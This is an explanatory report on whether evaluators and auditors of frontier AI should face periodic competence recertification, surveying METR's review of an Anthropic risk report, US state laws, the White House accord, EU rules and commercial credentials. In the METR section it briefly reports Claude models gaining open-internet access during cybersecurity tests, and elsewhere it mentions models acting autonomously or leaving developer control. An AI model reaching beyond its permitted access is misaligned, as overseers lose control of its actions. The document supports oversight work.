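# Should evaluators and auditors of frontier AI face periodic competence recertification?

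## What would it mean to recertify the people who evaluate frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They also increasingly bring in outsiders to run further tests or check the company's conclusions. Governments, customers and the public see little of the underlying evidence, so they depend on the competence of the people who do see it. Recertification is one proposal for securing that competence. Each person would have to pass a test again at fixed intervals to keep a credential.

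Recertification could apply to three groups. An evaluator tests what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance by giving it hacking exercises or measuring the length of the programming tasks it can finish alone. An auditor checks a developer's safety claims, controls or legal compliance against stated criteria and reports a conclusion, sometimes without testing the model. An internal red-teamer works for the developer and attacks its models to find dangerous behaviour and safeguards that fail.

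Most of the evidence is first produced inside the company. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes how internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. Outsiders may confirm that work, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks.

An outside evaluator's independence is a separate matter from its competence. In *Going pro?*, a study that draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) call a company's checks on itself first-party, reviews by contracted outsiders second-party, and reviews by outsiders with no contract with the company third-party. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside evaluators typically work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts. Much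 of what the industry calls third-party testing is therefore second-party by the *Going pro?* definition, and testing evaluators' competence would not change that.

### One review, from scope to publication

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, agreed to review the section with this argument. It did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of who did what.

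Anthropic's staff had produced the evidence. Opus 4.6 had scored too high on most of the company's autonomy tests for the results to be very informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

On 6 March Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement and opened a shared Slack channel for questions. METR sent back an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review, one assessing the report as it stood and one assessing the report with the corrections METR expected. It published both on 8 May. Anthropic could have redacted sensitive material but did not. It could also have vetoed publication, because the two organisations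 were still piloting the process.

METR's main complaints concerned the survey. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50%", so the answers were consistent with any risk from zero to nearly a half. Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic asked those five to clarify. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) counted that as a significant issue in the original version of its review. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on outside evidence, including its own measurements of the model and months of public use without credible reports of the feared automation. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

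*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides any AI audit into developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it. In this review, Anthropic collected nearly all the evidence in the report, while METR chose the criteria, judged the evidence and added its own measurements. METR was therefore both auditor and evaluator, so a rule based on job titles would have been hard to apply to its staff.

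METR exposed the weak points through its skill in survey design and careful inference. Its earlier trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity also helped, because they had led it to doubt people's estimates of how AI affects their own work. An examination on AI law, or on ways to trick a chatbot, would not have tested for any of this. METR also said that it had not looked deeply into Anthropic's treatment of AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

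The next job can call for different skills again. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate incidents in which Claude models had mistakenly gained access to the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and includes access to transcripts and employees, so the work is closer to an accident investigation than to a review of a written argument.

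### Credentials for people and credentials for firms

Certification is a statement by a certifying body that a person or organisation has met its standard. It does not by itself stop those without it from doing the work. A licence is a legal permission that a person or firm must have to practise. Registration puts a name on an official list and may not require proof of competence. Accreditation is an oversight body's finding that an organisation is fit to certify, test or audit others.

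People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), professional registration involves assessing a person's skills and experience against professional standards, rather than just adding their name to a list. So a "registered AI auditor" may have passed a demanding assessment or only filled in a form.

The roadmap compared three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the procedures they use, and accrediting their firms. It favoured starting with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two, though it also considered it premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. A consortium under BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, has since taken up the work. According to techUK (2026), a trade association in the consortium, the first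 year should produce a code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information auditors need from clients, to prepare for a later certification scheme.

Brundage and colleagues propose credentialing both people and firms. Individuals would earn tiered certifications with endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, and firms could gain accreditation based partly on their certified staff. People without a credential could still take part in audits in limited roles. An "auditor of auditors," modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, would supervise them all and could revoke accreditation.

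It matters whether a rule covers firms or individuals. A firm can keep its accreditation after its best tester resigns. A personal certificate moves with its holder, but it doesn't guarantee that the next employer will provide enough time, computing power or access. Groves and colleagues concluded that a team of deep specialists would work better than a single generalist, provided that its members can explain their findings to one another. An individual examination measures that ability poorly, if at all, and advocates of recertification have to accept this limit because recertification concerns individuals.

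### What a renewal rule has to settle

Recertification does not necessarily involve a test. An international vocabulary standard, quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Recertification* entry, defines it as "renewal of certification in defined intervals" and doesn't mention one. Bodies that certify people commonly follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17024. Under its 2012 edition, which European Accreditation quotes, such a body had to consider at least on-site assessment, professional development, structured interviews, work records, examination and checks on physical capability, but it did not have to require an examination. Alongside this clause, European Accreditation presents the rules for specialists in cathodic protection, which keeps metal from corroding. These specialists can renew with documents that show steady, successful work and updated knowledge. A third edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's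 *Conformity assessment* (2026), appeared in March 2026.

The proposal at issue is to renew a credential by test. Recertification can also mean completing hours of continuing education or paying a fee, but these show only that the holder attended something or paid. Only a test gives direct evidence of what the holder can do now, and only on the tasks it includes.

A recertification rule would first have to specify whom it covers. It could apply only to the lead auditor who signs the conclusion, or to everyone who handles the evidence, including company employees. It would also have to specify how to test them. A practical assessment, in which candidates do the job or a simulation of it, is closer to the work than a written exam but costs more. The practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that the field needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience,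 but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply them. Groves and colleagues propose separate certification tracks, which would spare a biosecurity specialist an exam in financial regulation.

The interval between tests is hard to set because the field changes unevenly. One interviewee in the same study described the practices for evaluating AI agents, systems that act with some autonomy, as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. A five-year certificate could span a change that large, while an annual test would take scarce evaluators away from their work every year. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors re-examine each part of a company at a pace that matches how fast it changes, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. The same approach might apply to people, with a new test whenever methods shift, though recertification would then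 no longer be strictly periodic.

Suppose that 200 evaluators hold a certificate, that 20 of them have fallen below the standard, and that a recertification test fails 80% of those 20 and, through bad luck or bad questions, 10% of the 180 who are still competent. The test then fails 16 people who should fail and 18 who should pass, so more than half of those who fail are competent, and four weak evaluators keep their certificates. A higher pass mark would catch some of the four but also fail more of the 180. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any imperfect test in a group where most people are good at the job.

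Failure needs a consequence, such as a resit, a period of supervised work or loss of the certificate. Losing the certificate matters only if a law, a regulator or a client requires one. Somebody must also run the scheme, and many of the interviewees in *Going pro?* thought their own organisation was best placed to do it. Besides this rivalry, the small size of the field is a problem, because most of the people able to write a good examination would also have to sit it.

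### The chain from test to safety

For recertification to make frontier AI safer, five things have to be true:

1. Evaluators' competence decays or goes out of date.
2. A test can detect this.
3. The rule makes people who have fallen behind relearn or leave.
4. Audits and evaluations get better as a result.
5. Better audits and evaluations prevent harm.

Any of them can fail, and a failure anywhere breaks the case.

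Skills going out of date is perhaps the most believable reason for recertification. METR's review took nine weeks from first documents to publication, and by then it included a note that its conclusions did not apply to another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. But people who test new models every month may keep up without a recertification rule. Outdated knowledge is more likely to be a problem for someone who left hands-on work several years ago but kept the title.

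Detection is harder. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to ask whether "capture the flag" hacking exercises measure a model's real offensive ability or merely its skill at puzzles. The same doubt applies to human candidates. Because careful validation takes time, the exam can also become outdated and reward people for remembering methods that the field has dropped.

Next, the test has to change what people do. In the invented example, it correctly fails 16 people. If half of them cram for the retake and then return to their old habits, the rule has improved or removed only the other eight. Some strong practitioners may decline to take the test. Groves and colleagues warn that if experienced people stay away, a certificate could mark its holder as a newcomer.

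More competent evaluators produce better audits only where a lack of competence was the problem. Some of METR's limits came from poor access to information. It received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees, and recertifying its evaluators would not have given it the full record. The UK government likewise lists poor access to information as a barrier to AI assurance, separate from the shortage of skills.

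A sound finding must then reach someone with the power and the will to act on it. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-deployment tests in which the UK and US government institutes found safety problems that developers addressed before release. The developers chose to respond, however, and a certificate does not give an evaluator the power to delay a release.

Evidence on one link in the argument is of little use in assessing the others. Interviews with AI practitioners can show that methods are changing, and case histories of failed evaluations can show whether lack of skill was to blame. Studies of doctors can show whether professionals who must requalify do better work, but not how quickly an AI evaluator's skills become outdated.

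The case for requiring recertification starts with the people who rely on audits. A regulator or a hospital usually cannot inspect the confidential evidence behind an audit of a frontier model, and often could not interpret it anyway, so it has to trust the auditor's judgement. A certificate earned once, on models that nobody uses any longer, is weak support for that trust. A practical test every year or two would be a small burden compared with the harm that a mistaken safety finding could allow, and it would identify auditors who have stopped keeping up before they sign an important report.

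Opponents can reply that the field has few qualified people and no settled body of knowledge to examine them on. A test would measure agreement with whoever wrote it, take time from evaluations and drive away some of the best evaluators, who have other well-paid options. It would also leave the client's veto, the missing documents and the short deadline unchanged, while the certificate would make the audit look sounder than it was.

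## What do laws and government agreements require of AI auditors today?

Governments have begun to call for outside audits of frontier AI but ask little of the auditors. As of December 2026, the main laws and agreements are two California statutes, an Illinois act, a White House accord and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. Most require competence in general terms. None appears to require individual auditors to pass a test, either to start auditing or to continue.

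### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405 became law in September 2026. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. The auditor can be a person, a partnership or a corporation.

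This definition leaves out much of the work of evaluating frontier models. If a developer hires specialists to test whether its model can break into a bank's network, and no state rule is at stake, their work is not a covered audit. It is debatable whether METR's review of Anthropic's risk report would count, since METR assessed an argument about risk rather than a system for obeying the law. The law probably doesn't cover internal red-teamers at all, because it applies to those who assess AI "on behalf of a third party."

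To register, an auditor must give its business name and contact details, list the California laws it audits under and describe its services in up to 500 words. It must also supply a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, though it may redact trade secrets. It must list any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds, but it can register without any. The statute requires no examination or minimum experience, and it does not require the agency to check that the auditor's methods work.

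To stay on the register, an auditor must pay an annual fee, which the agency may not set higher than the reasonable cost of running the scheme. No other requirement recurs on a fixed schedule, but an auditor must report, within 90 days, any change that makes its public entry materially wrong.

AB 1405 therefore works like a licence in that auditors may not do covered audits without registering, but its entry requirements are only those of a list. The legislature seems to have seen that people could mistake registration for a sign of approval, since the agency must post a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. But auditors must also display their registration number in all advertising for covered audits, and buyers may well take the official number as a sign of quality.

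The rules of conduct address competence by requiring a registered auditor to ensure that the people it assigns to an audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" to perform it, including any specialised expertise. Applying this duty to the team as a whole makes sense because one person rarely understands both virology and software security. But the auditor decides for itself whether its team is competent.

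Suppose a firm registers in 2029 with a virologist on staff, and she leaves in 2031. The firm stays on the register. If it then accepts an audit of a developer's controls against biological misuse, it has to find someone with the right knowledge, but it chooses that person itself and nobody examines them. If the firm's public entry listed a certification that only she held, it has to correct the entry.

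The state would learn of a bad choice mainly through complaints. Any member of the public can report misconduct on the agency's website, and an auditor may not retaliate against an employee who reports with reasonable cause. The agency may investigate, and it can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, which would help an investigator reconstruct what went wrong. But complaints are a poor way to find incompetence, because a client with a favourable report has little reason to complain and outsiders rarely see enough evidence to know that somebody ran a test badly.

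Other duties in AB 1405, which address missing evidence and conflicts of interest rather than skill, may do more for audit quality. Each report must describe anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. Auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the same subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

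The agency might also be able to require a periodic examination. Registered auditors must follow "any additional professional standards" it adopts on competence, among other subjects, and it has a general power to make regulations needed to carry out the law. But the requirement could be challenged in court, since the legislature did not mention a recurring test and an opponent could argue that such a test is not a professional standard.

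An examination adopted as one of these additional standards would also miss a large group. When accountants and accounting firms with a California licence or permit do attestation or assurance work, the law treats them as meeting all its independence and competence standards, including any the agency adds later, as long as they comply with accountancy's own rules. They must still register, and their profession's code requires competence and due care. But a two-person AI testing firm would have to take an examination that an accounting firm bidding for the same audit could skip. The state's accountancy board, rather than the agency, investigates complaints against accountants, then reports back to the agency.

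### Designation for demonstrated expertise

A companion statute, SB 813, requires more proof of competence from auditors that seek to become independent verification organizations (IVOs), a status it creates for those with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks. The same agency designates IVOs and has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit qualifications that demonstrate its competence, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the agency needs to verify its claims.

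The agency must at least consider whether an applicant has people with "sufficient technical expertise," can assess risks and choose suitable methods, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from those companies at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

Under this statute, the state must look at some evidence before it approves anyone. How rigorous that review is will depend on criteria the state has not yet written. The statute would probably allow it to have applicants evaluate a model with known flaws and count how many they find, or to accept CVs alone.

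A designation has no end date. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods and describes changes to its funding, governance or application. The agency must also review its own criteria regularly and revise them as the technology changes, but the statute does not specify whether existing IVOs must then qualify again. An organisation designated in 2028 could still hold its designation in 2035 with much the same methods, unless the agency suspended or terminated it. The agency can do so if, among other grounds, the organisation fails to follow appropriate standards or its conduct "reasonably calls into question" its competence. Outdated methods might meet these grounds, but officials would have to notice them and show that they do.

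Under early versions of the bill, California's attorney general would have designated private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant needed a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI models that act autonomously or leave their developer's control. The designated bodies would have certified AI models, and in the first version certification gave the developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption, which the claimant could rebut, that the developer had taken reasonable care.

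The enacted law has neither the three-year term nor the presumption. In a lawsuit, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, and no company has to hire an IVO. The summaries of the drafts give no reason for dropping the renewal term, but it appears to have been dropped in the same round of amendments as the legal protection. That would make some sense, because a state has more reason to recheck a body whose certificates shield companies from lawsuits than one whose reports are merely evidence. Even the early version would have renewed an organisation's approval based on its plan, without testing its staff.

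### Illinois, Virginia and Congress

Neither California law requires developers to hire an auditor, but Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

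The official summary of the Illinois act describes rules on auditors' access, audit reports, record retention and public disclosure. The auditor must be an independent third party, but the summary mentions no qualifications, examination or renewable approval. The developer must have the audit done and faces civil penalties for violations. It may therefore be able to comply by hiring an independent but weak auditor. The act directs the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security to issue guidance, which officials could use to describe a competent auditor, although guidance is usually less binding than a statute.

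Illinois will require its first audits a year before California has to open its register, and the same firms will probably want work in both states. California could designate IVOs sooner, but Illinois developers don't appear to have to choose one.

Virginia has moved more cautiously with HB 797, which provides for a study of licensing but does not yet require anyone to prove their skill. Licensing could be the strongest of these tools, because a state can make a licence conditional on whatever proof of skill it chooses.

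The US federal government has also considered certifying auditors. NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, has argued that protecting sensitive information and ensuring independence and expertise "may militate towards a certification process for qualified auditors."

In Congress, the June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would make the use of obsolete methods a ground for revoking an IVO's licence. This addresses the worry behind recertification, that a once-competent auditor may have fallen behind, more directly than California's general language about competence does.

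However, revocation and recertification put the burden of proof on different parties. To revoke a licence, a regulator has to suspect a problem, decide what "obsolete" means and defend its decision against a firm that wants to stay in business. That dispute could be long in a field with few settled methods. Under recertification, the licence holder has to prove it is still competent. Revocation takes less work when most auditors keep up, because the regulator can leave them alone, but recertification is better at finding auditors who have fallen behind without anyone suspecting it, provided the test is good.

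The draft has no legal force. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported on 30 September that Congress remained at an impasse over AI and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has a voluntary agreement in place of legislation. On 29 September 2026, the president and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have controls that monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training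 and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers.

The reported terms set no qualifications for an "auditor or evaluator." An accounting firm that has never elicited unwanted behavior from a model might therefore satisfy the third layer, as might a team of hackers that has never reviewed a company's governance.

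The accord also has no legal sanction behind it. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the administration announced no way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

The agreement gained deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish its work.

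A hiring deadline that sets no qualifications encourages companies to hire whoever is available. They may still choose well, since they know the field and a weak audit could embarrass them. But the auditor would have to start auditing controls in January, when the minimum standards for those controls may not exist until the end of the month, and readers of the report would have no common benchmark for judging the auditor.

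Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises an audit firm's objection that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work.

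Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules, adding the commercial argument that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers describe a real gap, but they also have an interest in such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter entry rules would tend to favour firms that already have accreditation.

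Minimum qualifications would only partly fill this gap, because an assessor could meet them once and never have to meet them again. Desai praises a new private offering that includes quarterly retesting, but it retests the AI agent, not the assessor. She also argues that both technical evaluators and assurance professionals are necessary, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. That is a good argument against California's decision to treat an accountancy licence as sufficient.

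The accord leaves room to add qualifications later. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the text leaves open the possibility that the measures might eventually become law. Any early standard for auditors could therefore come from the companies they would audit, which have the technical knowledge to write one but also an obvious reason to avoid one that makes audits slower or harsher.

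The same question of competence applies to official evaluators. The White House has its own process for reviewing models, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that outsiders do not know who the evaluators are or whether they are "even capable evaluators in the first place." Because outsiders cannot judge the evaluators' competence either way, the complaint is not evidence that they are incompetent, but it does show a use for a credential that outsiders could check.

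### What Europe asks of evaluators

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk," roughly the frontier models, to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model do harm. The article does not require an outside evaluator or set personal qualifications for evaluators. But because the state of the art changes, a provider that used a three-year-old method could break the rule even if all its staff were highly qualified.

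The Act sets more detailed requirements for the people the European Commission appoints. The Commission may evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so. These experts need scientific or technical expertise in AI, independence from AI providers and the ability to work carefully and objectively. Some may come from a scientific panel of up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. These terms are the closest the EU rules come to an approval that expires. The Commission can consider whether an expert is still up to date when a term comes up for renewal, but there is no examination.

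The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the most detailed description of a qualified evaluator. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined. Signatories must ensure that their evaluation teams combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being evaluated. The code lists several indications of this: a relevant doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience; having developed a published or widely used evaluation method for that risk; or three years of relevant work.

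The requirement covers a developer's own evaluation teams, which the US state laws mostly do not. A self-taught hacker with a good record can also meet it. But these indications all concern what a person did in the past. Somebody who earned a doctorate in 2012, or spent three years testing chatbots before AI agents were common, keeps that qualification for life. The company decides whether its team is good enough, although EU officials can question the decision.

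The code also expects signatories to use adequately qualified independent external evaluators, with exceptions. One applies when the model is about as safe as another that has already gone through the process. Another applies when the company searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The drafters evidently thought a shortage was possible. A stricter test of evaluators' qualifications would make the second exception easier to invoke, which could mean fewer outside evaluations.

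### Between the list and the test

Virginia's study and the federal draft impose no duties on auditors yet. The other instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Must they show competence? | Is there a test? | Does approval expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | People and firms | The auditor must ensure that its team is competent; accountants follow their own rules | No | Annual fee, with no new proof of competence |
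| California SB 813 | Organisations and individuals that seek IVO status | Yes, in an application to the state | None in the statute; criteria due by January 2028 | No fixed term; the state can suspend or end it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent third-party auditors | Not mentioned in the official summary | None mentioned | No approval mentioned |
| White House accord | External auditors or evaluators | No stated requirement | No | No approval to expire |
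| EU AI Act | Experts whom the Commission appoints | Yes, at selection | No | Panel members serve renewable two-year terms |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' evaluation teams and outside evaluators | Yes, mainly through past work or study; the company judges | No | No |

Testing auditors' competence would not always require a new law. California's agency could add a practical assessment to its IVO criteria before January 2028. It would then have to decide what happens to an organisation when one of its people fails, since the designation usually belongs to the organisation. The European Commission could ask panel members for evidence of recent hands-on work when their terms come up for renewal. The six companies in the White House accord could require current, proven skills in the contracts they are now negotiating, though they would have to agree on what counts as proof.

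Legislators had a good reason not to prescribe an examination by statute. Statutes are slow to amend, so auditors could be held to whatever was known the year the law was written. SB 813 avoids this problem by directing an agency to keep its criteria up to date. But updated criteria protect the public only if the agency also applies them to auditors it has already approved, which SB 813 leaves to the agency's discretion.

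## Which renewable credentials already exist for AI auditors and security testers?

Auditors who join California's register will have to list any relevant certifications they hold, and their clients will have to work out what those certifications mean. Several private bodies already sell credentials for auditing AI. Most expire, and holders usually renew them by reporting hours of activity and paying a fee. Penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, are more used to practical exams, and some have to pass one again every few years.

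### Credentials that renew by hours and fees

Several of the AI credentials concern ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI. The certification company PECB sets out the most detailed rules for auditors in its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme*, last revised in July 2026. Candidates for its Lead Auditor credential need five years of professional experience, including two in AI management, and 300 hours of audit work. They must also give two references, sign a code of ethics and pass a three-hour exam.

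The exam has 80 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 70%, and it doesn't require candidates to test a model. Sixty questions cover auditing, such as how to prepare an audit, collect evidence and report the findings. Another 12 cover the principles of AI and AI management systems, and the other eight cover the requirements of the standard.

The exam is open-book, and candidates may consult the standard, their course materials and their notes, according to PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook*. Each question has three options, so a candidate who knew 44 answers and guessed the other 36 would on average guess 12 correctly and score 56, the pass mark. Some questions are based on a scenario, such as the handbook's sample, in which an audit team finds that some of a company's documents lack version numbers and approval dates. That is a fair test of one part of an auditor's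 job, but it has little to do with finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

The exam costs $1,000 and the application for certification another $500 for candidates who skip the optional training course. The certificate lasts three years. To renew it, a Lead Auditor must report 90 hours of relevant activity and, under PECB's *Certification Maintenance Policy* (2026), pay $390 for the three years. Audits count toward the hours, but so do private study, coaching, seminars and training, so a holder could apparently renew without auditing anything after the exam. In PECB's example of a successful renewal, the holder reports 20 hours in the first year, 10 in the second and 60 in the third. Someone who falls short has 12 months to catch up before PECB may withdraw the certificate.

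PECB does retest people in a neighbouring field, through a credential for data protection officers linked to CNIL, the French data protection regulator. To renew it, holders must pass a new written test and show at least a year of relevant experience from the last three years, confirmed by an employer or client. The retest is probably due to the regulator, since PECB's other credentials renew by hours and fees. This shows that a commercial certifier can run repeat tests when a scheme requires them. AI auditing also changes faster than data protection law, so the case for retesting is probably stronger for AI auditors.

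ISACA, a global association for people who audit and secure information technology, sells a credential called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, candidates must already be certified information systems auditors, or be internal auditors or accountants with one of the listed qualifications and a role in IT audit or advice. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. ISACA's exam guide gives the breakdown as 46% AI operations, 33% governance and risk, and 21% auditing tools and techniques. The exam costs $459 for members and $599 for others, and certification costs a further $50.

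AAIA holders must complete ten hours of AI-related education each year and 30 over three years, as set out in ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?*. They must also pay $20 or $35 a year and keep their original audit or accounting credential active. ISACA asks randomly chosen holders for written proof of their hours, which guards only against invented hours, and anyone who does not comply loses the certification. Holders do not retake an exam to renew, according to the AAIA's *Certification* entry in O*NET OnLine, a US database of occupations.

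ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified* gives candidates five years after passing the exam to apply for certification. Someone who passed in 2025 could therefore first become certified in 2030, based on questions written before most of the models then in use existed, and would never have to retake the exam.

The AAIA's entry rules also exclude many people who evaluate frontier AI. A METR researcher who has never qualified as an accountant or IT auditor, for example, cannot become certified. That is reasonable for a credential designed to teach auditors about AI, but a law requiring "a recognised AI audit certification" could exclude strong evaluators and admit auditors who have never tested a model.

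A third credential, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), covers governance more than auditing. It is offered by the IAPP, the main international association for privacy professionals. IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* sets no prerequisites and lists the exam at $649 for members and $799 for non-members. According to IAPP's *Certification Maintenance Fee*, holders must earn 20 education credits every two years and, unless they keep up their membership, pay $250. The table gives the prices for non-members.

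| Credential | Needed before certification, besides the exam | Cost to obtain | Renewal | New test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECB Lead Auditor | Five years' experience and 300 audit hours | $1,500 | Every three years: 90 hours and $390 | No |
| ISACA AAIA | An existing audit or accounting credential | $649 | Each year: 10 hours and $35 | No |
| IAPP AIGP | None | $799, plus the first $250 maintenance fee | Every two years: 20 credits and $250 | No |

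### One title, several standards

PECB's competitors sell certificates with almost the same name. CertiProf's *ISO 42001 Lead Auditor Certification* costs $150, including one exam attempt, and lasts three years. TRECCERT's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Certification Fee* lists a sale price of €519, which includes a check of the candidate's experience. The TRECCERT exam has 150 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 60%. GSDC advertises a closed-book exam of 62 questions with a pass mark of 70%, and its certificate lasts five years.

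These figures do not show which exam is hardest, since a 60% pass mark on difficult questions can be more demanding than 70% on easy ones. But a client who sees "ISO 42001 Lead Auditor" on a CV learns little without knowing who issued it. Certificates with nearly identical titles expire after three years in some cases and five in another, so it is hard to believe that any issuer measured how fast an AI auditor's knowledge goes out of date.

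Engineers' and auditors' associations have also created credentials. IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, certifies people to assess the ethics of AI products under its CertifAIEd framework. IEEE verifies applicants' work experience, requires a course and an exam, and issues a certificate that holders must renew after three years.

The *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) from BABL AI, a US company that audits algorithms, describes five courses, covering machine learning, risk and impact assessment, governance, the statistics of testing, and auditing. For the professional certification, candidates must also complete a capstone project, take an exam with a case study, and follow a code of conduct. A project can show whether someone chooses a sensible test and notices when the data do not support the conclusion, which a multiple-choice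 exam can't. However, the handbook's table of contents has no entry for renewal, so the scheme's main strength seems to be its initial assessment.

Shea Brown, BABL's chief executive, also co-founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (BABL AI, 2023). When the association began in late 2023, it planned to offer resources, training and "eventually certification standards," according to IAPP's *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry*. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the association was still developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise other people's training. It appears to have no credential to renew yet. Groves and colleagues found that ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit schemes for AI regulations, trains and certifies auditors under its own programmes.

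### Auditing the system around the model

Organisations, as well as people, can get ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. To have its AI management system certified, an organisation hires a certification body, which sends a team of auditors and decides whether to issue the certificate. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for these certification bodies (ISO, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certification body is fit to certify AI management systems.

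ISO/IEC 42006 is more specific about auditors than any of the laws in California or Illinois. Each auditor must have a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of full-time practical work in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. They also need at least 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits. Within the last five years, they must have completed either ten audit days or three management system audits under a more experienced auditor. Those audits do not have to involve AI, since quality management and information security audits also count.

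The team leader must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management system audits. These should normally be ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but information security audits are acceptable for up to two years after the year of publication. The drafters presumably had little choice, because nobody could have started if only people who had already led AI audits could lead them.

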